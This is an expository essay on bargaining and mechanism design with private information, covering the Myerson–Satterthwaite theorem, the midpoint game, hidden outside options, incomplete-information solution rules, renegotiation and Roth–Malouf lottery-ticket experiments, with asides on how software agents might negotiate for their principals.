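One scheme carries out every good trade by charging the buyer the seller's reported price and paying the seller the buyer's reported price. Each party's report affects whether the sale happens but not the price that party pays or receives, so neither has a reason to lie. For the bicycle, the buyer would pay $40 and the seller would receive $80, so a third party would have to supply the other $40. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no scheme that carries out every good trade needs a smaller average subsidy. The average subsidy is 1/6, or $16.67, per pair, including pairs that don't trade.

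Trade can be efficient without a subsidy if parties can't refuse to take part. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1979) with a mechanism of this kind. Under it, a party that already knows its preferences may expect to lose, in which case it would stay out if it could. The same party might have been glad to sign up before learning its reservation price, which makes advance agreements attractive for agents that expect to trade often.

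### Naming prices and meeting in the middle

*Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) studies trades in which both parties shade their prices and each allows for the other's shading. The buyer names a bid and the seller an ask at the same time. They trade only if the bid is at least as high as the ask, and the price is the midpoint of the two.

With both reservation prices uniform between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which bids and asks are straight-line functions of the reservation prices. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* derives it by weighing a small change in the bid. Suppose the seller asks a + kc, where a and k are constants still to be found. A bid of b then succeeds if c is at most (b − a)/k. Raising the bid by a tiny amount ε has two effects:

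- It wins over a few more sellers, with probability ε/k. The price in those trades is about b, so each is worth v − b to the buyer.
- It adds ε/2 to the price of every purchase he would have made anyway, which happens with probability (b − a)/k.

At the best bid these balance, so v − b = (b − a)/2, which gives b = (2/3)v + a/3. (An honest seller has a = 0, and the buyer with a limit of $80 then bids $53.33, as above.) The same calculation for the seller gives an ask of (2/3)c plus a third of the highest bid any buyer makes. Solving the two conditions together, we get:

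bid = (2/3)v + 1/12

ask = (2/3)c + 1/4

The bid reaches the ask only if v − c is at least 1/4. On the $100 scale, pairs with less than $25 to gain don't trade.

| Seller's true price | Buyer's true price | Ask | Bid | Sale price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $80 | $51.67 | $61.67 | $56.67 | $16.67 | $23.33 |
| $10 | $40 | $31.67 | $35.00 | $33.33 | $23.33 | $6.67 |
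| $60 | $90 | $65.00 | $68.33 | $66.67 | $6.67 | $23.33 |
| $40 | $60 | $51.67 | $48.33 | none | $0 | $0 |

In the second row, the reported surplus is $3.33, and the midpoint price divides it evenly. But the true surplus is $30, and the seller gets more than three quarters of it. She could exaggerate her price by $21.67 because her true price was near the bottom of the range, while the buyer understated his by only $5. The sale price is always (v + c + 0.5)/3, which equals the true midpoint only when v and c add up to 1.

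This is a problem for anyone who applies a selection rule to what the parties report. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules would all split the true surplus evenly here. A mediator that computes the midpoint of the reported prices is not following any of them, even though the gains it records would be equal.

The mediator could instead do the shading itself. It would announce that it will approve a sale only if the buyer's reported price exceeds the seller's by at least $25, and that the formula above will set the sale price. Both parties could then safely report their true reservation prices, and the outcomes would be the same as in the sealed game.

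### How much is lost

Half of all pairs have a worthwhile trade, but only 9/32 of pairs trade in this equilibrium. The lecture notes *Auction and Mechanism Design* show that these trades have an average surplus of 1/2, so expected gains are 9/64 out of a possible 1/6, or about 84%. Nearly 44% of the worthwhile trades fail, but the share of value lost is smaller because the failed trades are the small ones, worth about $12 each on average.

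Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that with these uniform odds no other game that parties can decline to play does better. In this case, their general condition requires completed trades to have an average surplus of at least 1/2, since a smaller surplus can't give both parties enough reason to be honest about their reservation prices. If pairs trade whenever their surplus is at least d, the average surplus is (1 + 2d)/3. That reaches 1/2 when d is 1/4, and giving up the smallest trades meets the condition with the least lost surplus.

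| Procedure | Share of pairs that trade | Expected total gains | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade, with a subsidy | 1/2 | 1/6 | 100% |
| Midpoint game, straight-line equilibrium | 9/32 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of $50 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises profit | 1/8 | 1/12 | 50% |

The midpoint game has many equilibria, according to MIT OpenCourseWare, so 84% should not be read as a forecast. In some equilibria, both parties name the same fixed price or refuse to trade. A fixed price of $50 achieves 75% of the possible gains, and one of $95 achieves very little. A fixed price has one advantage for agents that don't know the odds. Each party only has to compare the price with its own reservation price, and its answer is the same whatever it believes about the other side.

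Even more good trades are lost when a profit-maximizing broker controls the only channel for trade. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's uniform example, the broker allows a sale only when the gap is at least $50, which would block the bicycle sale. Half of the possible gains are lost, and the broker keeps half of the rest.

All this assumes that parties who fail to agree stop negotiating. In the last row of the earlier table, an ask of $51.67 and a bid of $48.33 would reveal both true prices to anyone who knew the equilibrium. The pair would see that they had $20 to share and would want to reopen talks. But if they had expected a second chance, they would have shaded their offers more the first time. Van Damme and Lang (2024) raise a similar worry about renegotiation in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*. The theorem also applies to longer haggling, because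 the revelation principle covers it too. The losses may then come from delay instead, as parties hold out to show that their limits are tight.

### Ways around the theorem

An outside subsidy prevents the loss of good trades if someone is willing to pay it. Research surveyed in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that the losses also shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but this is little help to two parties who can trade only with each other.

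The impossibility result also depends on the assumption that any price in the interval is possible. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case in which the seller's reservation price is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. A fixed price of 2 then allows the only worthwhile trade, and nobody has a reason to lie. But if every price in between has even a small chance of occurring, full efficiency is again impossible.

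If reservation prices are correlated, for example because both depend on the bicycle's condition, each party's price is evidence about the other's. A mediator could then attach a bet to each report, so that a buyer who claims a low limit wins money if the seller's price is also low and loses money if it is high. An honest buyer breaks even on average, while one who understates their limit loses on average. Such bets can in principle cancel the advantage of private information, but few principals would let a purchasing agent accept them. The bets have to be very large when the correlation is weak, and the mediator must know the odds precisely and be able to cover its own losses.

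A simpler way to remove the obstacle is for both agents to be certain that trade is worthwhile. In the swap of X and Y, suppose A doesn't know B's exact values but knows that B values a unit of X at somewhere between half a unit of Y and one unit. A values it at four. The full swap of ten for ten is then efficient and acceptable whatever B's values are, so they can agree on it without A asking about them. The drawback is that the terms ignore how much B gains, a difficulty that returns when only the disagreement payoffs are hidden. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, design their tests of language models so that trade is always worthwhile, with sellers' and buyers' price ranges that never overlap. With several goods, agents often have more private information. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two agents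 and two assets, and each agent's type consists of three numbers instead of one.

The theorem also depends on how the parties value money. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that two privately informed parties can trade efficiently if they are sufficiently risk-averse, or if changes in their wealth affect their valuations enough. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can suffice. The theorem is therefore less general than its usual summary suggests, although a firm that buys thousands of cheap items is probably close to risk-neutral about each one.

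### Could software agents prove what a deal is worth to them?

If both parties could prove their reservation prices, they would not need to be paid to report them honestly, and they could make every worthwhile trade and split the true surplus equally. But if a buyer proves that his limit is $80 and the seller proves nothing, the seller may demand $80, so each side would want to disclose only if the other does too.

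Computer programs may be able to make that kind of commitment, because one program can in principle inspect another's code. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, model agents that can commit to reveal private information if the other agent's commitments meet certain conditions. They prove sufficient conditions under which such agents can reach fully efficient outcomes without a mediator, and describe programs that would do so.

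Some parties would still prefer secrecy to full disclosure with an equal split. A buyer with a limit of $100 expects to gain $25 under disclosure and about $28 in the midpoint game, and every buyer with a limit above about $85 also expects to gain more in the midpoint game. But refusing to disclose might reveal that a buyer's limit is high. If only buyers with high limits refuse, a seller who meets a refusal will ask for more.

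Secure hardware is another approach. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) considers an inventor who must reveal an idea to sell it but can't charge for it once it is revealed. It proposes that both sides' AI agents meet inside a sealed computing environment, where the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent. They divide its value by the Nash rule, so an inventor who could realise 40% of the value alone would receive 70%. If they agree, the system releases the invention and the payment together; if not, it deletes everything. The hardware can be broken into, so the scheme protects only secrets whose value is low enough that the expected penalties deter the hardware providers from colluding to steal them. Agents can also misjudge the price, and the proposed safeguards are a cap on the buyer's budget and a right for the seller's agent to refuse.

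This works because the hidden fact is something an agent can examine. A sealed environment can show that a program ran correctly on the number its principal gave it, but it can't show that the number was true. If both principals use agents that prove what their instructions are and split the difference, the principals are playing Chatterjee and Samuelson's game themselves. The bicycle's buyer would tell his agent that his limit is $61.67, and the seller would tell hers $51.67. A pair with only $20 to gain would again fail to trade. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about sellers' pricing software: verifiable evidence can separate real restraint from empty promises only within a clearly defined boundary.

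Some components of a principal's utility do leave evidence that others can check. A supplier can show audited costs, and a seller with a rival bid of $55 can show the signed offer. The offer proves that she could get at least $55 elsewhere, but not that it is her best bid. A seller with no rival bid would not want to prove that, so a buyer who sees no document may reasonably suspect that no rival bid exists.

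## Theory with hidden disagreement payoffs: responsiveness against efficiency

Suppose that in the swap of X and Y, B falsely claims, without showing a document, that a third trader has offered it goods worth 30. B's disagreement payoff is still 20, so a mediator who believes the claim will underestimate B's gain from every deal by 10.

| Rule | X that B keeps, honest report | X that B keeps, false claim | B's true gain | A's gain |
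|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0 | 0 | stays at 10 | stays at 30 |
| Nash | 1.25 | 3.75 | rises from 12.5 to 17.5 | falls from 25 to 15 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.5 | 3.75 | rises from 15 to 17.5 | falls from 20 to 15 |
| Egalitarian | 3.33 | 5 | rises from 16.7 to 20 | falls from 16.7 to 10 |

B benefits from the lie under three of the four rules. The exception is the utilitarian rule, because B still appears to break even at the full swap as long as it claims no more than 30. If B claimed 40, the mediator would have to let it keep 5 units of X to get its consent, and B's true gain would be 20.

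A buyer who understates his limit risks losing the purchase, but B risks little by exaggerating its disagreement payoff here. If everyone knows that A's disagreement payoff is 10, B can claim a payoff as high as 45 and some deal will still look acceptable to both. But if both sides exaggerate, there may seem to be no such deal. If A claimed 30 and B claimed 40, for example, A would seem to need a deal that leaves B at most 2.5 units of X, and B would seem to need at least 5.

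A mediator who ignored such claims would ignore some true ones, and people usually think that a party with a good alternative deserves better terms. Fisher and Ury's negotiation manual *Getting to Yes* advises bargainers to improve their best alternative for this reason. Van Damme and Lang point out that, under all the major bargaining rules, a better outside option never hurts the party that has it when information is complete. They ask whether a mechanism can keep this property when nobody can check the claims.

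### When everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile

In the bicycle sale, the parties did not know whether they should trade at all, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem depends on that doubt. Van Damme and Lang remove it. In their model, both parties know every utility except the other's disagreement payoff, and both know that some agreement beats disagreement for each of them, whatever those payoffs are. They call a mechanism efficient if it always ends in a Pareto-efficient deal. A mechanism is responsive, in the sense used here, if a party's expected utility under it depends on that party's own disagreement payoff. (Van Damme and Lang's word for this is "cardinal".)

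Efficient mechanisms are easy to find in this setting. Suppose B's outside option is worth either 20 or 30, only B knows which, and A's is worth 10. A mediator could announce that B will keep 2 units of X whatever either party reports. Neither has a reason to lie, both gain, and the deal is efficient. The same is true of any fixed amount from 0 to 7.5 units, so the parties still have to choose among many acceptable deals.

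Few of these mechanisms would satisfy a supporter of the Nash rule, which selects 1.25 units for one version of B and 3.75 for the other. But if a mediator offered both outcomes, both versions of B would claim 30.

The argument also works when A's outside option is private, if the two options are independent. An efficient mechanism never ends in disagreement, so B never receives its outside option. B therefore values every possible result the same whether its option is worth 20 or 30. Because the options are independent, B also expects the same reports from A in both cases, so any report B could make is worth the same to it in both. If B expected more from an honest report in one case than in the other, it could do better in the worse case by making the report from the better one. Honesty is therefore possible only if B expects the same utility in both cases, which means the mechanism isn't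 responsive.

A mechanism can still vary the terms a little, giving B more X after some combinations of reports and less after others, as long as the differences average out for each version of B.

### What responsiveness costs

A mediator can deter B from overstating the value of its option by sometimes cancelling the trade. Suppose B keeps 1.25 units of X if it reports 20. If it reports 30, it keeps 3.75 units, but the mediator cancels the deal with probability q. If B's option is worth 20, an honest report gives it a utility of 32.5, while claiming 30 gives it 37.5 if the deal goes ahead and 20 if it doesn't. The two reports are equally good when q is 2/7, or about 29%. If B's option is worth 30, it loses less from a cancellation. At the same q, it expects 35.4 from an honest report and would get 32.5 from reporting 20, so it accepts the risk.

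The mechanism is now honest and responsive, but in 29% of the cases where B has the better option, it cancels a trade that would have gained A 15 and B 7.5. Van Damme and Lang derive a general limit on responsiveness. When the parties' outside options are independent, a one-unit improvement in a party's option raises its expected utility by at most the probability of disagreement. In the example, B's option improves by 10, and 2/7 of 10 is 2.9, which is the difference between 35.4 and 32.5. A mechanism that cancels only 1% of deals must therefore be almost completely unresponsive.

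### When one outside option is evidence about the other

The argument seems to depend heavily on independence. If A and B sell into the same market, a boom for one might be a slump for the other, and A's own situation would then be evidence about whether B's claim is true.

Suppose the parties' outside options are perfectly negatively correlated, so that B's is good exactly when A's is poor. The mediator can ask both parties about their options and cancel the trade if their reports contradict each other. Honest reports never do, so the mediator never has to cancel a trade when both parties are honest, and the terms can favour whichever party has the better option.

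Van Damme and Lang's Theorem 1 shows how fragile this is. If the efficient frontier is a straight line and every combination of outside options has some chance of occurring, however small, then no efficient mechanism is responsive. Once mismatched reports can come from honest parties, cancelling the trade after a mismatch is inefficient. The conclusion holds in full until the correlation is perfect, so full efficiency still rules out any response at 99.9% reliability, although it permits a great deal at 100%.

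The proof treats the reports as moves in a game and scales each party's utility so that its favourite outcome counts 1 and the other side's favourite counts 0. On a straight frontier, the two utilities from an efficient deal add up to 1, so one party's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a value v, which is the average utility A can guarantee itself by choosing its reports well, while B can guarantee itself 1 − v. An honest A makes the best report it can, given what it expects B to report, so every type of A gets at least v. Every type of B likewise gets at least 1 − v. Since the two parties' average utilities add up to exactly 1, no type can get more than its minimum. Every type of A therefore gets v, whatever its outside option is worth.

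The frontier is also straight if the parties care only about expected money and can pay each other any amount. The previous section mentioned bets that reward honest reports when private information is correlated. Those bets can't make an efficient mechanism responsive here, because with no outsider to take the other side, one party's winnings are the other's losses. A third bargainer with correlated information can change this, as in van Damme and Lang's example, where three parties reach efficient, responsive outcomes.

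### A dollar that nobody can divide

Van Damme and Lang illustrate the theorem with two people who must decide which of them gets an indivisible dollar. If they can't agree, each gets 25 cents. The only efficient agreements are lotteries over who receives the dollar.

With complete information, the standard rules give the more cautious person a better chance of winning. This reverses the earlier result that a party does better against a more risk-averse opponent, because here the agreement is a gamble and only disagreement pays safe money. Relative to the dollar, disagreement is worth more to a cautious person than to a less cautious one.

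Attitudes to risk are usually private, though. If both people know that each prefers a coin toss for the dollar to a sure 25 cents, the theorem applies. A mediator who wants an efficient outcome and treats the two symmetrically must propose the coin toss, no matter how cautious either person is.

### Bent frontiers

The frontier in the swap of X and Y bends at the full swap, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it. Van Damme and Lang prove the same result for bent frontiers if the outside options are independent or at least one party has only two possible types. So a B whose option is worth either 20 or 30 still can't get better terms from an efficient mechanism by reporting 30.

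With three types on each side and correlated options, exceptions exist. In van Damme and Lang's example, each party's favourite outcome is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. Each party is either strong or weak, and almost every pair consists of one strong and one weak party. The mechanism works as follows:

- If one party reports that it is strong and the other that it is weak, the strong party's favourite outcome is chosen with probability 1/6 and the compromise with probability 5/6. The strong party expects 0.75 and the weak party 0.58.
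- If both report that they are weak, they get the compromise.
- If both report that they are strong, one of them gets its favourite outcome and the other gets nothing. Each strong party also reports one of two labels, and whether the labels match determines who wins. These labels are the reason each party needs three types.

A weak party that claims to be strong will almost certainly face a strong opponent. It then enters an all-or-nothing gamble worth 0.5, less than the 0.58 it gets by being honest. A strong party that claims to be weak gets 0.7 instead of 0.75. The gamble deters lying, so the mechanism never has to cancel a deal. Every final outcome is efficient, because once one party has everything, no change can help both.

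This exception is real but not very reassuring. As van Damme and Lang note, two parties who learned that they were both strong would rather take the compromise than gamble. If the mechanism allowed this, weak parties would claim to be strong and get 0.7. The example also requires both sides to know the odds well enough to work out how likely a lie is to end in the gamble.

### Equal gains judged at three moments

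The egalitarian rule has a worse problem than the others. If B's outside option improves by one unit and A's gain stays the same, the rule requires B's utility to rise by one unit. Under the limit above, B's expected utility can rise that fast only if disagreement is certain.

Van Damme and Lang use this to examine the requirement that each party, knowing only its own outside option, expect the same gain as the other. They show that if the outside options are independent, an honest mechanism that meets this requirement must choose disagreement except possibly when both parties have their worst possible options. Without monetary transfers, neither party gains anything even in that case, so the requirement is met with both gains at zero.

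The rule is less self-defeating when the parties' options are correlated. In another example, each party's option is worth 0.1 or 0.25, and a party expects the other's to differ from its own 80% of the time. When the options differ, the party with the better one wins the prize with probability 0.625. When both are poor, the parties toss a coin. When both are good, they fail to reach a deal, but this happens in only 10% of pairs. Every type gains 0.3 on average.

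The rule also looks different if the mediator compares gains at another moment. Economists distinguish three:

- Ex ante, before the parties learn their types.
- Interim, when each party knows its own type but not the other's.
- Ex post, when everyone's type is known.

Suppose B's outside option is equally likely to be worth 20 or 30, and A's is worth 10. Equal gains ex post would require B to keep 3.33 units of X with the poorer option and 5 with the better one, so B would always claim the better one. Equal gains at the interim stage would require the parties not to trade. But a mediator who only wants equal gains ex ante can fix B's share at 4.17 units, which gives A a gain of 13.3 and B an average gain of 13.3. This is efficient and gives neither party a reason to lie.

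Whether it is fair is less clear. B gains 18.3 if it has the poorer outside option and 8.3 if it has the better one. B might have accepted the average as fair before learning its option, but may not find it very persuasive afterwards if it gains only 8.3. Judging fairness ex ante seems more reasonable for an agent that trades many times with different outside options.

### Three rules for bargainers with private information

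Rules designed for incomplete information have to weigh the interests of types that might not exist. Van Damme and Lang compare three such rules in a second version of the dollar example, where each person gets 10 cents if they fail to agree. Each person is independently risk-neutral with probability 0.9 and cautious with probability 0.1. Everyone gets a utility of 1 from the dollar, but a risk-neutral person gets 0.1 from the 10 cents and a cautious person gets 0.4.

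If these attitudes were public, the Nash rule would give a cautious person a 65% chance of winning against a neutral one. When attitudes are private, a neutral person who falsely claimed to be cautious would raise his expected utility from 0.485 to 0.635. The three rules handle this incentive to lie differently.

| Rule | Two neutral people | One cautious, one neutral | Two cautious people | Neutral person's expected utility | Cautious person's expected utility | Pairs with no deal |
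|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-ante utilitarian | Coin toss | Coin toss | Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |
| Harsanyi–Selten | Coin toss | Cautious person wins 54% of the time | No deal | 0.496 | 0.526 | 1% |
| Myerson | Coin toss | No deal half the time; otherwise cautious person wins 90% of the time | No deal | 0.46 | 0.625 | 10% |

(Van Damme and Lang print 0.415 for the neutral person under Myerson's rule, but the outcomes they list give 0.46.)

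**The ex-ante utilitarian rule** maximizes the sum of both parties' expected utilities before either knows its type, so each type counts in proportion to its probability. In the dollar example, every efficient mechanism achieves the largest sum, and symmetry then selects the coin toss from among them. The rule needs a common utility scale, and it gives no extra weight to a type that does badly. In the example, the cautious person gains only 0.1 over disagreement, while the neutral person gains 0.4.

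**The generalized Nash rule** comes from Harsanyi and Selten (1972), in *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*. It counts the gain that each type expects at the interim stage, when it knows only its own type. If U_t is the expected utility of type t, d_t its disagreement payoff and p(t) its prior probability, the rule maximizes the product, over all types of both parties, of

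(U_t − d_t)^p(t)

A type with a probability of 0.1 thus enters the product with an exponent of 0.1. In the dollar example, each person contributes (U_neutral − 0.1)^0.9 × (U_cautious − 0.4)^0.1. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which applies the rule to agents that cannot communicate, explains where the exponents come from. Harsanyi and Selten adapted Nash's axioms and added two:

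- Splitting types: if one type is divided into two with identical options and utilities, whose probabilities add up to the original one, the solution does not change.
- Mixing probabilities: if two problems differ only in the probabilities of the types and have the same solution, then a problem whose probabilities are an average of theirs has that solution too.

The first axiom rules out an unweighted product. Suppose an analyst splits the neutral type into "neutral, born on a weekday" and "neutral, born at a weekend". An unweighted product would count the neutral type's gain twice and so favour that type more. If each type's gain is raised to the power of its prior probability, the two new factors multiply to give the original one, so the irrelevant label has no effect.

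Van Damme and Lang question whether splitting is always harmless. In their example with a bent frontier, the two kinds of strong party have the same preferences and beliefs and differ only in their labels, yet those labels allow a mechanism that would be impossible without them.

Harsanyi and Selten originally maximized their product over the equilibria of a particular bargaining game and lotteries between those equilibria. Myerson's *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* (1977, published as an article in 1979) brought the rule into mechanism design by maximizing the product over all incentive-compatible mechanisms.

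Under the rule, a deal is lost only when two cautious people meet. This discourages lies with little loss, because such pairs are rare and each person in them values the 10 cents at 0.4, not far below the 0.5 they assign to the coin toss. A neutral person who pretends to be cautious loses more by ending up with 10 cents.

**The neutral solution** from Myerson's *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information* (1984) also works at the interim stage, but it doesn't set each type's weight by its probability. It starts from the idea that a party's demands may reveal its type. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* illustrates this with a seller who knows the quality of an object. A good object is worth $5 to her and $10 to the buyer, and a bad one is worth nothing to her and $5 to the buyer. The buyer thinks the object is good with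 probability 2/5, so he would pay up to $7 without further information.

Suppose the seller can dictate any terms the buyer will accept. If the object is bad, she wants to sell it for $7. If it is good, she prefers a plan in which the buyer pays $10 for a good object and $5 for a bad one, but a sale at $10 goes through only half the time. With a good object, that plan gains her $2.50, compared with $2 from selling at $7. But if she asks for $7 only when the object is bad, the buyer will infer that it is bad and refuse. She therefore needs a demand she could make in either case. The two-price plan is safe because the buyer would accept it whatever he inferred about the object. Myerson argues that both types of seller should demand it.

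Under one of Myerson's axioms, if each party has such a clear demand and tossing a coin to decide who dictates is efficient, the result of the toss is a solution. Another axiom, which resembles Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, extends this to problems where the coin toss is wasteful. Salamanca illustrates it with a sale in which the object is worth $10 to the buyer and nothing to the seller, and the seller pays a 60% tax on anything she receives above $5. A dictatorial seller would keep $7 and a dictatorial buyer would gain $10, so the coin toss gives her $3.50 and him $5 on average. Selling for $5 is better for her and no worse for him. The coin toss would have averaged $5 each without the tax, and that outcome is still available with it, so the axiom selects it. Under the remaining axiom, probability invariance, probabilities matter only through their products with utilities.

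With private information, the need to keep people honest has an effect like the tax. Myerson's method accounts for this by replacing each party's utility with a virtual utility. *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (Myerson 1982) describes virtual utility as exaggerating how much a type differs from the false types that might imitate it. In the dollar example, neutral people are tempted to imitate cautious ones, so the cautious person's utility of 0.4 for the 10 cents becomes a virtual utility of 0.9, while the neutral person's stays at 0.1. For two cautious people, total virtual utility is 1.8 from disagreement and 1 from the dollar, so they disagree. For a mixed pair the totals are equal, which lets the solution choose disagreement half the time.

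Of the three rules, Myerson's favors the cautious person most and produces the fewest deals. It would suit a party with a strong position but not a mediator who cares about the combined payoff, since one pair in ten leaves with a total of 20 cents instead of a dollar.

### If the parties can reopen talks

Both rules that respond to outside options sometimes leave the parties without a deal that each would prefer to no deal, and the parties may then try again. In the swap, suppose B has reported 30 and the mediator has cancelled the trade. A still has 15 to gain from letting B keep 3.75 units of X, B has 7.5 to gain, and A now has good reason to believe B's claim. If they trade after all, the cancellation no longer deters exaggeration, and a B whose option is worth 20 would also claim 30.

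Myerson recognised the difficulty in his 1984 paper and illustrated it with a strike. A firm that can afford only low wages might accept a strike to prove it. But as soon as the strike begins, the union knows that the firm is poor, and both would rather settle at once. Myerson argued that the parties might still keep to the original mechanism, but van Damme and Lang were not fully convinced. They conclude that efficiency is necessary if renegotiation is possible, since rational parties won't adopt a mechanism whose result they expect to overturn.

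Whether an inefficient mechanism survives depends on when the parties can renegotiate. In 1983, Bengt Holmström and Myerson called a mechanism durable if the parties would not vote unanimously to replace it when each knows only its own type. Some inefficient mechanisms are durable. Van Damme and Lang describe one that gives the first party its favourite outcome 80% of the time if the second reports a poor outside option, and ends talks if the second reports a good one. No other mechanism is better for the first party, so it would vote against any change. But if the vote comes after the parties hear that talks have ended, both will want a deal. Van Damme and Lang prove that only efficient mechanisms survive this later vote.

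Giving up responsiveness also has drawbacks. A fixed deal has to be good enough for the strongest type each party might be, and every weaker type receives the same terms. If B's outside option could be worth anything up to 40, the deal must let B keep at least 5 units of X even when its option is worth 20. A party that spends money finding a better alternative may get nothing in return, so it has less reason to look for one. Van Damme and Lang therefore call the advice in *Getting to Yes* incomplete when the other side can't observe the improvement.

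They don't think the ex-ante utilitarian rule is a satisfactory replacement either, because of how it treats the different types of one party. They conclude that theory does not yet have a good rule for parties who have private information and can't fully commit. That seems right for a one-off trade between principals who can call each other after their agents fail to agree. An inefficient mechanism is easier to justify on a platform that handles many trades and can enforce its cancellations, although the platform would have to stop the parties from meeting elsewhere.

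Parties may also disagree about which mediator to use. Van Damme and Lang cite a 2017 paper by Kim in which each bargainer is either strong or weak. A weak bargainer who asked for the mediator that suits weak types would reveal its weakness, so everyone proposes the mediator that strong types prefer, even though both bargainers would have expected, before learning their types, to do better with a different one.

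The impossibility results allow an efficient mechanism to respond to public information. B could get better terms if everyone knows that suppliers like B usually have good alternatives, but B's own unsupported claim to have one would still have no effect.

The parties could also wait until the claim can be checked. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2020), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, study parties whose private information becomes public or verifiable by the time they carry out the agreement. A and B could then agree that B keeps 3.75 units of X if records confirm an outside option worth 30, and 1.25 units if they don't. This contract rewards a real offer without cancelling any trades. The paper models negotiation over such contracts as a two-stage game. As bargaining frictions vanish, and under mild technical conditions, every interim-efficient limit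 of the game's equilibria belongs to Myerson's 1984 solution.

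## Evidence from people: how information changes the split

People often bargain without knowing what a deal is worth to the other side, and they usually still settle. Their habits matter for agents because language models learn from human writing, and because principals may expect an agent to get terms an ordinary person would call reasonable.

### Dividing lottery tickets

An experimenter has to know the bargainers' utilities to test the Nash rule. Early experiments assumed that utility is proportional to money. In 1975, Nydegger and Owen asked ten pairs to divide 60 poker chips, worth one cent each to one player and two cents each to the other. If utility is proportional to money, the Nash rule gives each player 30 chips. All ten pairs gave 40 chips to the first player and 20 to the second, so each player earned 40 cents. But a defender of the rule could reply that the players' utilities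 weren't proportional to money.

In *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, Roth and Malouf (1979) got around the problem of unobservable utilities by having pairs of players divide 100 lottery tickets. A player with 40 tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal cash prize and otherwise got nothing. If the pair didn't agree in time, neither got anything. If a player's utility is set at 1 for winning the prize and 0 for winning nothing, a 40% chance has a utility of 0.4, however cautious the player is and however large the prize. The experimenters therefore knew every pair of utilities the players could reach, and the Nash rule gives each player 50 tickets.

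The players exchanged typed messages and proposals anonymously through separate computer terminals. In 11 pairs both players knew both prizes, and in 8 pairs each player knew only his own. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports the results as player 1's average lead in tickets.

| Prizes of players 1 and 2 | Most tickets player 2 could have | Lead if both knew both prizes | Lead if each knew only his own | Lead that equalises expected money |
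|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60 | 1.9 | −1.3 | 0 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100 | 34.6 | −2.5 | 50 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60 | 21.6 | 2.5 | 50 |

When players didn't know each other's prizes, they split the tickets almost equally. When they did know, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets. In the third game, that player got 34.6 more tickets than the other, a split of about 67 to 33. This gave the player with the smaller prize expected winnings of 84 cents and the other player $1.23.

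The games with a limit of 60 also test the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Player 2 could get at most 60 tickets and player 1 could get all 100, so the rule gives 62.5 tickets to player 1 and 37.5 to player 2, a lead of 25. Players with equal prizes mostly ignored the limit. This fits Nash's disputed axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it also fits a simple habit of dividing things in half.

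### Why this conflicts with rules about utilities

The possible utilities were the same whether or not the players knew each other's prizes. A rule that depends only on those utilities must therefore choose the same division in both cases, but the players divided the tickets differently depending on what they knew. Measuring utility in expected dollars doesn't explain the difference, because the egalitarian rule would then give 75 tickets to player 1 in the third game for informed and uninformed pairs alike.

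Roth, Malouf and Murnighan (1981) tested whether knowing the prizes mattered because it gave the players more to argue about. They stated each prize as a number of chips with a cash value. Some players knew how many chips were in the other's prize but not what those chips were worth. These players could make every argument about chips that earlier players had made about dollars. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that they divided the tickets about equally, even when one prize contained more chips. People seem to treat unequal money as a reason for unequal shares, but not unequal amounts of an invented currency.

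The even splits among uninformed players seemed to support the Nash rule, but people might simply have been halving whatever they could count. Roth and Malouf tested this in a 1982 experiment in which 46 pairs divided chips that they could exchange for money. In some games, player 1 had to give up two chips for each extra chip player 2 received, so the Nash rule gives 75 chips to player 1 and 37.5 to player 2, a lead of 37.5. Pairs who knew only their own chips' value usually took 50 each, and player 1's average lead in these games was never above 8.

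When both players knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much, player 1's average lead across the games rose to 42. Of the 41 efficient agreements, 37 lay between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng interpret such results as compromises between conflicting ideas of equality (*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, 2020).

But people didn't insist on equality when it would hurt one player without helping the other. In another lottery game, player 1 could have at most 60 tickets and player 2 at most 30. Cutting player 1 to 30 would have made their shares equal. Of 19 pairs, 17 took the full 60 and 30, and only one took 30 each. Roth and Malouf concluded that the best description was a variant of the egalitarian rule that picks the efficient deal closest to equal gains.

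### Who knows, and who knows who knows

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) tested whose knowledge of the prizes affected the split. One player had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, so equal expected winnings of $4 each would require 20 tickets for the first player and 80 for the second. There were four conditions: neither player knew both prizes, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or both did. In half the pairs, both players also knew which condition they were in, while players in the other half knew only that their opponent might or might not have been told both prizes.

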